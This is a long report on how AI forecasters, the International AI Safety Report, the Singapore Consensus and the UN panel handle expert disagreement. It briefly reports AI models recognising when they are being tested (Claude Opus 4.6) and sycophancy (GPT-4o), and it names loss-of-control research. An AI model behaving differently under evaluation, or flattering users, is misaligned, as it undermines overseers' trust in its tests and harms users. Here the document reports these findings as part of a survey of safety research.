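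Some forecasters extend trends, while others look for what might stop them. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that if METR's time horizons kept growing steadily, "you can put it on a calendar". Participants raised a shortage of computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and a shortage of data in five. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat trend extrapolation, which gives some support to extending trends. But this result does not show which trend to extend, because economists who expect growth near its historical average and AI researchers who expect time horizons to keep doubling are both following trends.

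Experts also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started by observing that more intelligent species, including humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Each group thought the other was predicting something unusual. Fisher and Severini think the burden is heavier for people who predict a transformation, particularly if they call it inevitable rather than likely. A reader of the adversarial collaboration's summary similarly argued that sceptics can point out that such a catastrophe has never happened, while their opponents need longer arguments. This may explain why the concerned group relied on theory, though the theory could still be wrong.

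The choice of experts can also determine the result. The AAAI mostly heard from academics, while Field and colleagues deliberately included people from leading AI companies. The tournament compared specialists with people who had good forecasting records. Fisher and Severini would include more historians and others who study how technologies change societies. They note that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed". If temperament matters that much, adding more specialists of the same kind will not make the result more reliable.

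### Ways to print a disagreement

A report has to summarize all of this in a few sentences. The table shows several ways to describe the ten invented experts' forecasts.

| Form | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts disagree" | Experts disagree about whether AI will carry out AI research without human help by 2035. | Readers cannot tell whether the difference is small or large |
| Range | Experts put the chance at between 1% and 50%. | It sounds as if most answers lie in the middle |
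| Full distribution | Five experts put the chance at 1% and five at 50%. Nobody gave a figure in between. | It gives no reasons |
| Minority note | The panel puts the chance at 1%. Five members dissent and put it at 50%. | An even split has no minority, so the drafters must decide whose view comes first |
| List of cruxes | Ana, who says 50%, would say 70% if AI completed month-long research projects by 2028 and 20% if it did not. Ben, who says 1%, would say 3% or 0.5%. | It takes more space, and the experts may have missed the real crux |

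The IPCC's confidence terms would not solve the problem either. "Low confidence" suggests that all ten experts are unsure, but half of them are almost certain the event will not happen. The IPCC can describe alternative interpretations when its authors cannot agree.

A good default is to print the distribution, so readers can see how many people hold each view, and then the cruxes, so they know what evidence to watch for. With thousands of respondents, a chart can replace the list of individual answers. In Karger and colleagues' study, the economists' median forecast for US growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario was 3.3%, but the combined distribution ran from 1.2% at the 10th percentile to 6.4% at the 90th. A government planning only for the median would be unprepared for much of what these economists thought possible.

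A minority note works better when a few people dissent from a shared text for a clear reason. The phrase "experts disagree" is useful mainly in a headline or summary that leads directly to the details of the disagreement.

### Is consensus the right aim?

Bommasani hopes to build consensus at the NeurIPS conference through trials that include a year-round working group, a special track for papers and a public debate. Surveys before and after the conference would show how much researchers already agree.

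Some researchers would object that policy is not NeurIPS's business, or that its members are too divided. Bommasani answers that the conference already publishes work on policy, and that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before years of work through the IPCC brought them closer. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, a problem Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage.

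Consensus on long-term risk looks unlikely in the near future, because thoughtful people in the tournament and the adversarial collaboration spent weeks or months on the arguments and hardly changed their minds. But Bommasani's examples are narrower. Researchers would try to agree on which tests of AI systems are valid, how much those tests cost, and whether governments should identify risky models by the computing power used to train them, by test results or by both. New experiments could settle at least some of these questions.

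Fisher and Severini show the problem with mistaking a joint statement for the view of a whole field. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, with many prominent signatories. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "scientists and experts" had declared AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war. His account left out experts who expected AI to be beneficial and those who doubted that it would transform society at all.

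A joint statement can also hide differences among its signatories. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration regarded even a 1% risk as high. Someone with that view could sign a call for action alongside someone who puts the risk at 50%. Their agreement would be real and useful to a government deciding whether to act, but the government could learn very little from it about how likely a catastrophe is.

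Expert disagreement would matter more if a treaty depended on expert agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty whose limits would loosen once a council of experts judged that the risk had fallen far enough. Governments might reject that judgement because they weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or are more or less cautious. Finke suggests that the council could instead rule on specific technical problems that governments had chosen in advance.

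Consensus is therefore a reasonable aim for test results, definitions and the choice of what to measure next. For long-term forecasts, a panel that insists on one number must either hide its disagreement in an average or persuade some members to accept a figure they don't believe. Agreeing on the questions and publishing everyone's answers would be more informative.

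## The International AI Safety Report, 2023 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report has to present expert disagreement in a single text that dozens of governments can use. The series began in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit, where 30 countries agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. As host, the UK commissioned the report and supplied its secretariat, according to a letter from DSIT, the British science and technology department, to a parliamentary committee.

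Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, announced that he would chair what was then called the "State of the Science" report. The report's name has changed twice since then, and Bengio has chaired every edition.

| Publication | Date | Summit it preceded | Contributors | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul | 75 | Capabilities, risks and technical safeguards |
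| First full report | 29 January 2025 | Paris | 96 | The same subjects in more depth, plus open-weight models |
| First key update | 15 October 2025 | None | | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second key update | November 2025 | None | | How developers and governments manage risk |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Delhi | Over 100 | Emerging risks from the most capable systems |

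When the UK government launched the interim report, it expected the final version by the end of 2024. That version came out a month late, about 15 months after the summit, which is still faster than any IPCC cycle. The report's procedure has little in common with the IPCC's, although Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes the report as inspired by the IPCC.

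### How the writers produce a report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the interim and first full reports. It called for a review of the rules before any later edition. The process that Bengio and colleagues describe in the 2026 report is much the same, though, and the two accounts together give these steps:

1. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
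2. The writers draft their sections, and outside specialists review the early drafts.
3. The team combines the sections into one draft. The Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on it.
4. The writers and the chair consider the comments and revise the text.
5. The panel sees a near-final version, and members can have any remaining disagreement printed in a footnote or an appendix.
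6. The chair makes the final decision on content, including the wording.

The secretariat, at the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits.

Only about a third of the 96 experts behind the first full report wrote it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists the chair, 30 writers, 32 senior advisers and 33 panel members. The 2026 edition has two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, three chapter leads and 28 other writers. Thirteen of them had also written for the first full report.

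AI companies had no formal part in the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). The chair wrote in a closing note that the team had excluded private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. However, Japan had nominated a Sony executive to the advisory panel. The chair also invited companies to submit evidence for the next version, since they had made most of the recent advances and also did research on safety.

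Fourteen companies reviewed the first full report, in 2025, and 18 reviewed the second, in 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both. OpenAI appears only on the 2026 list, and Zhipu, the only Chinese company on the 2025 list, is not on the 2026 one. About 30 civil society groups also reviewed the 2026 report, including several from Africa and Asia. Five of these groups employed one of the report's writers, so they were not entirely outside reviewers.

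The Safety Report's rules, unlike the IPCC's, do not require the writers to answer comments in writing or to publish the exchange. Readers can see which companies commented, but not what they asked the writers to change or whether the writers agreed. This is a gap in a report that depends on companies for much of its evidence, and publishing the comments would be an easy way to close it.

### What the advisory panel can and cannot do

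Governments, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who include officials, academics and people who work in industry. The rules give the Bletchley countries' nominees a smaller role in writing the report than Bengio suggested in 2024, when the UK government quoted him as saying that these countries "will all have a hand in its writing".

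Under those rules, the panel meets at least twice for each report. Its members advise on the content, comment on drafts and may have their dissent recorded. They also promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel, updated in July 2025. Members cannot choose the writers, block a sentence or vote on the text.

| Decision | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
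|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Governments agree on the outline | The chair decides, with the panel's advice |
| **Writers** | Governments and others nominate; the Bureau selects | The chair appoints |
| **Comments** | Authors reply in writing, and the IPCC publishes the replies | The writers consider them |
| **Wording of the summary** | Governments approve each line | The chair decides |

Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 report that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. They include a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments, the contributors or the chair.

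This arrangement is quick, and it protects the science from diplomatic bargaining. A government can object to a finding, but it cannot hold up publication until the writers soften it. However, governments have less at stake in the result than they do at the IPCC, because a government that has a nominee comment on a draft of the Safety Report has not agreed to its findings.

### How the reports treat disagreement

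Under the rules, the chair and secretariat must seek consensus within the panel. If they fail, the chair decides, and members who still disagree can have their views noted.

One panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used this option in the interim report, where two notes appear under the heading "Differing views". In the first, Seoighe called the report's tone "excessively negative". The report acknowledged that people could still shape the future of AI, but Seoighe thought its language might suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would take the report less seriously as a result.

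The second note called for more on how generative AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and on the regulations that might help. Seoighe also described the lack of attention to human rights assessments as a significant omission. Organisations can carry out these assessments before they deploy an AI system.

Neither of the full reports has a section for differing views, although the rules also allow such views in footnotes. The drafters may have dealt with most objections before the final version, or members may have seen little benefit in publicly disagreeing with a text their governments had not endorsed. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the comments.

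The reports describe disagreement in the wider field separately, mostly in words. On the pace of progress, the interim report contrasts experts who think a slowdown is "by far most likely" with others who consider extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". It notes that the likelihood of large-scale job losses, AI-assisted attacks and loss of control "is debated among researchers". It attributes this debate to different expectations about how fast AI will improve, what society will do to limit the risks and how well those measures will work.

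Those reasons are more useful than just stating that experts disagree, but the reader can't tell whether "some experts" means two people or half the field. In both the interim and the first full report, the contributors wrote, "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In the 2026 edition, the writers describe a high degree of convergence on the core findings, though some questions remain divisive.

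The rules require writers to identify where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. They include no equivalent of the IPCC's calibrated language. The interim report's glossary defines about 50 terms, but none for likelihood or confidence. When Bengio and colleagues call several very different paths to 2030 "plausible", a reader cannot tell whether the word means a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

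Bengio and colleagues tried to be more specific in 2026 by drawing on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. This gives readers some numbers from professional forecasters without requiring the writers to agree on figures of their own. Nobody has made forecasts for many of the findings, though, and a fixed vocabulary would be most useful for those, even if the writers often had to report that the evidence was too weak to assign a confidence level.

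### The late note and the key updates

Work on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024. In the eight weeks before the report was published, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3. The model did significantly better than any earlier one on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On some tests, it outperformed many, but not all, human experts.

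Bengio added a two-page "Chair's note" at the front of the report, saying that many experts, Bengio included, had until recently thought the result on one test of abstract reasoning was out of reach. Bengio took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. The results also suggested that developers could overcome some earlier limitations by giving a model more computing power for each problem. This makes models more expensive to run, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model that researchers could reduce this cost.

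Bengio asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. The note also cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI had information about how o3 performed on work more open-ended than the tests, and that no evidence confirmed or ruled out major new risks.

Adding the note was clearly better than publishing a report that left out o3. Presenting it as the chair's own kept it separate from the text that 96 people had worked on. However, the newest and arguably most important evidence in the report probably received the least review.

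In 2025 the team began publishing short updates between editions, because AI was changing too much for one report a year. The Office of the Chair announced the first in October, in *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. That update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The office announced a second, on risk management, in November. One of its main examples was that three leading developers had released new models with stronger safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons.

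Key updates let the writers respond to news within months and reuse the material in the next full report. They are narrower than a full report, so a reader who wants the whole picture has to combine several documents with different dates. They also don't remove the delay in the full report, which still needs time for review after the writers stop collecting evidence.

### The narrower scope of 2026

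All editions cover only general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition is narrower and concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental impact. It also drops the first full report's separate sections on market concentration and on the divide between countries that can do advanced AI research and those that cannot, and adds a section on risks to human autonomy.

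The main text is about a third shorter as a result, with the conclusion starting on page 146 instead of page 214. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues is still long, at 220 pages with 1,451 references.

Bengio gives two reasons for the change, which followed extensive consultation. Careful analysis is more valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is especially high there, and a narrower report avoids repeating the work of other bodies, particularly the UN's scientific panel on AI. The report refers to the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park, which singled out safety risks at the frontier but also recognised wider concerns such as fairness and privacy.

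The change reversed an earlier plan. In May 2024, Bengio wanted the next report to say more about the environment and about unequal access to AI. The first full report did, and the section on the environment grew from at most two pages to about 11. The report published a year later had no such section. Seoighe's request for broader coverage of AI's effects on society has also become harder to meet within this series.

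What counts as an "emerging risk" is partly a matter of judgement. The 2026 report covers scams and fake intimate images, which do not always require the newest models, but leaves out bias, which can affect even the most capable systems. A topic can also be important without being new. The case for the narrower scope is therefore mainly practical, because a small team with a yearly deadline can cover a few subjects well, provided that someone else covers the rest.

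Changing the scope also makes the editions harder to compare. Readers cannot tell from this series whether the evidence on AI and privacy became stronger between 2025 and 2026. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study reduces this problem with its standing questions, and the Safety Report could do so by covering a short list of topics in every edition.

### Why the United States is missing

Bengio lists nominees from 30 countries in the first full report, including Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. In July 2025 the UK government still listed an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues counted 29 countries. The printed list contains every country from the previous report except the United States. (The phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations", which appears in the 2026 report, is still correct because it includes the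 EU, the OECD and the UN.)

Bengio confirmed at the time of publication that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The reason is not publicly known, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked. US officials may have objected to something in the text, or the decision may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international agreements. The US left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

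The timing makes a late objection to the content somewhat more plausible, because an administration determined to avoid the report from the start would have had little reason to keep a nominee for months and send comments. But a late change in general policy would fit the same timing. The US could have asked for a note of dissent, so that readers knew what it objected to. Instead, it is missing from the list without explanation, and someone who reads only the 2026 edition might not realise that the US had ever taken part.

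The loss of US support probably had little effect on the text. Governments don't approve the report, so none can stop it by withholding support. At least nine of the 2026 writers worked at US universities, and the largest American AI companies were among the reviewers. The loss is mainly political, because most leading AI developers are American and their government can now treat the report as other countries' work.

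### Criticisms and replies

As chair of the Safety Report, Bengio appoints the writers, sets the scope and settles disputes. He is also one of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Salvaggio's complaint that Bengio's concerns shaped the UN panel's definition of AI was poorly supported, but a similar complaint about the Safety Report is more reasonable, because the rules let the chair decide the final wording.

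The report's contributors hold varied views on AI. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share many of Bengio's concerns, and Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a writer of both full reports, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and dismisses fears of an existential threat, is not listed as a contributor or named reviewer in any edition. Nearly all the 2026 writers listed affiliations in Europe or North America, although the panel represents every inhabited continent.

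The reports include some protection against bias in the sources. In the interim report's reference list, an asterisk marks every work published by an AI company and every preprint with at least half its authors at one. Readers can see when a claim rests on a developer's own research. The rules also require openness about contributors' interests. These measures help readers judge the evidence, but they don't show how the chair chose between two acceptable writers. Letting the panel comment on the list of writers before the chair confirms it would reduce concern about that choice without giving governments control of the text.

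Seoighe's criticism of the tone raises a different problem, that a report on risks may leave readers with too dark a view of AI as a whole. The writers answer that they set out to assess risks, not to weigh them against benefits. Every edition mentions the benefits near the beginning, and the writers argue that people will enjoy them fully only if the risks are managed. This is a fair defence of the content but a weaker one of the effect on readers, since a minister who reads only one document about AI may not remember what it left out.

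Much of the 2026 report concerns harm that is already happening, such as fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks, but its narrower scope could strengthen the impression that the series is about extreme dangers. The report distinguishes these current harms from risks that are more uncertain but could be severe. Grouping both under "emerging risks" makes sense for people who manage AI systems, but makes it easier for critics to overlook the current harms.

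Some governments would like a different emphasis. In a foreword to the 2026 report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that AI safety in developing countries is closely tied to inclusion, and called fair access to computing power and data essential. That edition dropped the report's section on the AI research divide. Its writers can reply that the UN panel is better placed to address these questions, but that division of work succeeds only if governments read the panel's report as well as this one.

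The series covers only general-purpose AI, which leaves out systems such as facial recognition. Bengio defended the choice in 2024 by saying that general-purpose AI had advanced especially fast, but he conceded that it is difficult to separate any group of AI systems cleanly from the others. The choice was sensible for a team that had six months to write its first report, but it means the series is not an assessment of AI in general.

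Bommasani's objection that the process synthesises evidence without really forming a consensus deserves particular weight, because Bommasani has been a writer on all three reports. The panel discusses the text, and the chair has to seek agreement before deciding. But only two meetings are required, whereas IPCC authors spend years arguing, and most AI researchers have no part in the process. For now, the reports are better evidence of what a large and fairly diverse team could accept than of what AI researchers as a whole believe.

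### The next edition

Bengio's team does not appear to have published another key update or announced a third edition between February and early December 2026. At a Delhi summit session on 20 February, Bengio stressed the importance of independent assessments and promised to keep supporting them, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

Earlier editions came out shortly before international summits. The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. If the third edition follows the same pattern, it will appear about 16 months after the second, compared with 12 months between the first two. Without an update before then, governments would be relying on evidence about a year and a half old.

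Bengio now also co-chairs the United Nations' panel of 40 experts with the journalist Maria Ressa (*Panel Members*). Having the same person lead both assessments should make it easier to divide up the subjects and avoid contradictions. It also means a government that turns to one for a second opinion on the other's view of AI risk will be consulting an assessment led by the same scientist.

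## Agreed research agendas, 2023 to 2026

Some of the scientists who assess what is known about AI have also tried to agree on what to study next. People who sign a research agenda agree that certain questions matter, but they don't have to agree on the answers.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants have since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. They issue a joint statement each time. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" for AI development and presented them to senior Chinese officials. Chatham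 House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cites that meeting as evidence that scientists can keep talking while their governments compete.

The London statement of April 2026 forecasts that, on current trends, criminals and other groups with few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. It also asks governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay (Tsinghua AIR, 2026). This is more than the Singapore Consensus asks its contributors to endorse, but scientists who meet specifically to prevent extreme risks can probably agree on forecasts and demands like these more easily than AI researchers in general.

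### How the Singapore Consensus came about

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US and the UK refused to sign the joint declaration. On 26 April, Singapore hosted a scientific meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, which led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025), published on 8 May. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, said that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). But the Paris declaration was a political text for governments to sign, whereas the contributors in Singapore spoke for themselves, and only about research, so their agreement doesn't show that their governments were any closer to agreeing.

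A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell and Zhang, prepared a consultation draft. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report and on existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. The committee sent it to all participants, and the writers revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. In describing the process, they mention no vote and no way to record dissent.

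To avoid arguing about words, Tegmark and colleagues included a glossary that explains only how their own text uses each term, and did not claim that their definitions were better than others. They limited the agenda to technical research on general-purpose AI and left out research on policy. It has three areas:

- **Risk assessment:** measuring how likely and how severe harm from an AI system could be.
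- **Development:** specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and checking that it meets the specification.
- **Control:** monitoring systems after developers have built them, and intervening when necessary.

### The 2026 edition

Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. The updated text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), followed in July, with over 100 contributors from 13 countries.

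The 2026 contributors include people from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, while the 2025 list includes no one from a large Chinese technology company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft appear on both lists, as do the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes and the EU's AI Office. Neither list includes anyone from the US federal government.

The main change is a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm that AI causes. Several other subjects also moved.

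| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | Part of control | A separate area |
| Tracking how AI spreads and how people use it | Part of control | Part of societal resilience |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Separate heading | Combined with benchmarks and audits |
| Metrology (the science of measurement) | Separate heading | No heading of its own |
| Infrastructure and institutions for AI agents | No heading of its own | Separate heading, plus a companion report on agents |

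Casper and colleagues gave resilience its own area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They were particularly concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They estimated that these models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and warned that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. Once such a model is public, its developer cannot recall it, so other people have to prepare for its misuse. Metrology no longer has its own heading, but unreliable measurements are still covered under system evaluations.

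The companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents:

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity, auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight |

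These principles concern how companies should build and run agents, so they go beyond a research agenda. The evidence behind them is uneven. Companies can already follow some of them with existing tools, but experts also agreed that groups of interacting agents should be kept stable, which researchers are still working out how to do.

### Open questions about measuring and predicting risk

The questions on risk assessment bear most directly on the AI trajectory, because better answers would also improve forecasts. The 2026 edition asks, among other things:

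- **Do test results predict what happens in real use?** Benchmarks consistently make AI agents look more reliable than they are in real work.
- **How can anyone test a model that recognises a test?** Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often said it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developers' intentions.
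- **What is the worst a model could do?** Testers can report only the worst behaviour they find, so they tend to underestimate the risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of GPT-4o, which went on to endorse some people's unhealthy behaviour.
- **When is a capability too dangerous?** Developers need practical thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities create an unacceptable risk in a particular use.
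- **How much AI research does AI already do?** Researchers still lack basic measures, such as how companies divide research work between people and AI, and whether automated safety work is keeping up with automated work on capabilities.
- **How likely are people to lose control of AI?** Researchers can test for some of the necessary abilities, such as copying itself to another computer, but a system may have one of these abilities without being able to escape control.

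Casper and colleagues also want better ways to predict AI's effects on society. They cite a study of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. They recommend methods that engineers use in nuclear safety and aviation but AI developers rarely use, including structured ways to analyse risks that have not yet materialised. The UN's scientific panel, which reported the same month, also named gaps in the evidence.

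Several of these questions could become cruxes, but the Consensus does not give them the precise wording and deadlines they would need.

### Why rivals can agree

Companies and governments compete to build more capable AI, but some safety research gives whoever has it little advantage over rivals. The Consensus calls such topics "areas of mutual interest". Tegmark and colleagues compare them to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. The 2026 edition gives the example of filters that keep child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons out of training data. These filters are easy to share, and no developer benefits from having that content in its data.

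Both editions cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries were safer if neither set off a weapon by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

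Much AI safety research does not meet that last condition. Bucknall and colleagues warn that working with a rival could advance dangerous capabilities, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or let the rival hide a flaw in shared software. For instance, training models on human feedback made them safer but also more useful, and tests of whether a model can help build chemical or biological weapons may involve secret information. They think the most suitable subjects for cooperation may be shared protocols and ways of verifying what other parties are doing with AI. Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both this paper and the Consensus, so the two documents are not fully independent.

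The claim that sharing gives away no advantage is true of only part of the agenda. Tegmark and colleagues acknowledge that their list includes areas where the parties may compete, and that methods for bringing out more dangerous capabilities in a model could be too sensitive to share. Rivals can still agree on the whole list, because agreeing that a topic deserves research does not oblige anyone to publish the results.

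### Why they do not need the same forecast

People with very different expectations about AI can want an answer to the same question. The 2025 edition quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly", and treats this disagreement as a reason for more research.

Ana and Ben, the invented experts who put the chance of fully automated AI research by 2035 at 50% and 1% respectively, should both want a reliable measure of the share of AI research that AI does now. Ana would expect that share to rise quickly and Ben would expect it to level off, so each would have a chance to prove the other wrong.

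The 2026 edition does contain forecasts. Casper and colleagues report a "broad expectation" among scientists that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, will spread to other models and cause disruption within months. They also write that a major biological attack with the help of AI "may be possible within months or years". Contributors who doubted either forecast could still support better tests and defences, but they might consider them less urgent.

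One way to check whether the agenda works without a shared forecast is to ask how its priorities would change if AI progress were slow or fast.

| Priority | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for child sexual abuse material | Urgent, because the harm is already happening | Equally urgent |
| Tests that predict real-world behaviour | Useful for years | Just as necessary, but they go out of date sooner |
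| Trials of AI's effects on mental health | Researchers can start small and expand, as they do with new drugs | New models may replace the one in the trial before the results arrive |
| Measures of automated AI research | Useful for confirming that progress is slow | Among the most urgent priorities |
| Defences against biological attacks | Worthwhile, because current models may already help attackers | More urgent, because stronger open-weight models would soon follow |

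All five belong on the list whether AI progress is slow or fast, but their order changes. A funder who could afford only one large project might reasonably choose a long mental health trial if progress were slow, and measures of automated AI research if it were fast. Researchers can therefore agree on which questions to ask without agreeing on the AI trajectory, but agreeing on how to divide the money will be much harder. The conclusion of the 2026 edition fits this pattern, since its writers were encouraged by the level of agreement but conceded that not all contributors agreed on how to prioritise the research.

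Between the two meetings, AI agents became much more capable and misuse grew. The revision kept the three original areas, but the writers' view of what was most urgent changed considerably.

### What has followed so far

There is little evidence that the Consensus has led to new funding or research projects. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026), the organisers' page for the second meeting, calls for faster investment in safety research. The executive summary of the 2026 edition expresses hope that the text will inform funding decisions, but names no grant or project that resulted from the first edition. It also says that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety work. Grants often take more than a year to arrange, and funders may not say what influenced them, so some effects could be hard to see.

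Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart jointly tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive data during 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service (Singapore AISI, 2026). Some agents completed a task correctly but still mishandled the data, which a benchmark that checked only the final result would have missed. Singapore also ran a challenge in which participants from 14 countries looked for data leaks in English and regional languages.

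Neither project is clearly a result of the Consensus. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singaporean officials describe an earlier regional testing challenge as a separate initiative, so the later one might well have happened anyway. Two contributors to the first edition, Yi Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also chaired the launch of AIR Net (2025), an international research network on AI development and governance. This shows that some contributors work together across borders, but not that the Singapore meeting led them to do so.

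### Does such a long list set priorities?

According to SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the organisers' goal for 2025 was to prioritise research areas as well as identify them. They wanted to avoid an agenda to which everyone could add a favourite topic, because it would be easy to agree on but not much help to a funder who has to choose.

Their fullest answer is a note for policymakers in the 2026 edition, which picks out the research that experts consider most urgent in seven fields:

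- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models
- loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development

This is more useful than the full agenda, but it still contains about 35 research directions, plus five that apply to every field. The note does not rank the fields or suggest how much to spend on each. It is most helpful where it identifies problems that more research alone will not solve. In child safety, for example, the science is fairly mature, and the main challenges are getting companies to adopt common standards and making safeguards hard to remove. A government could do more good by getting companies to use existing tools than by paying for another way to detect abusive images.

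At the next meeting, the organisers could ask each contributor to divide 100 points among the seven fields, once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming fast progress. Publishing all the answers would show funders which priorities have wide support and which depend on how fast AI is expected to progress.

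## The United Nations scientific panel, 2024 to 2026

The United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel reports to all 193 UN member states, whereas the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus involved scientists from a few dozen countries at most. The panel published its first report in July 2026 and a shorter brief, about an incident at OpenAI, in September.

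### How governments agreed on a panel

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020 and convened it in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that the advisory body's members spent nearly a year identifying gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that those discussions needed a scientific basis. In September 2024 they recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). Member states agreed to create both that month in the Global Digital Compact, a wide-ranging agreement on digital technology.

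The compact left the details open, and governments settled them 11 months later in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, wrote about them for the Council on Foreign Relations. By his account, developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and play a larger part in nominating experts, while wealthier countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies.

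The exclusion of military subjects became stricter during the talks. In June 2025, the UN General Assembly draft stated that the resolution covered only non-military AI. By July, the draft also limited the work of the panel and the dialogue to non-military subjects, as does the final text. The panel has since concluded that it may not cover the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where this concerns the military.

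### What the resolution requires

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. |
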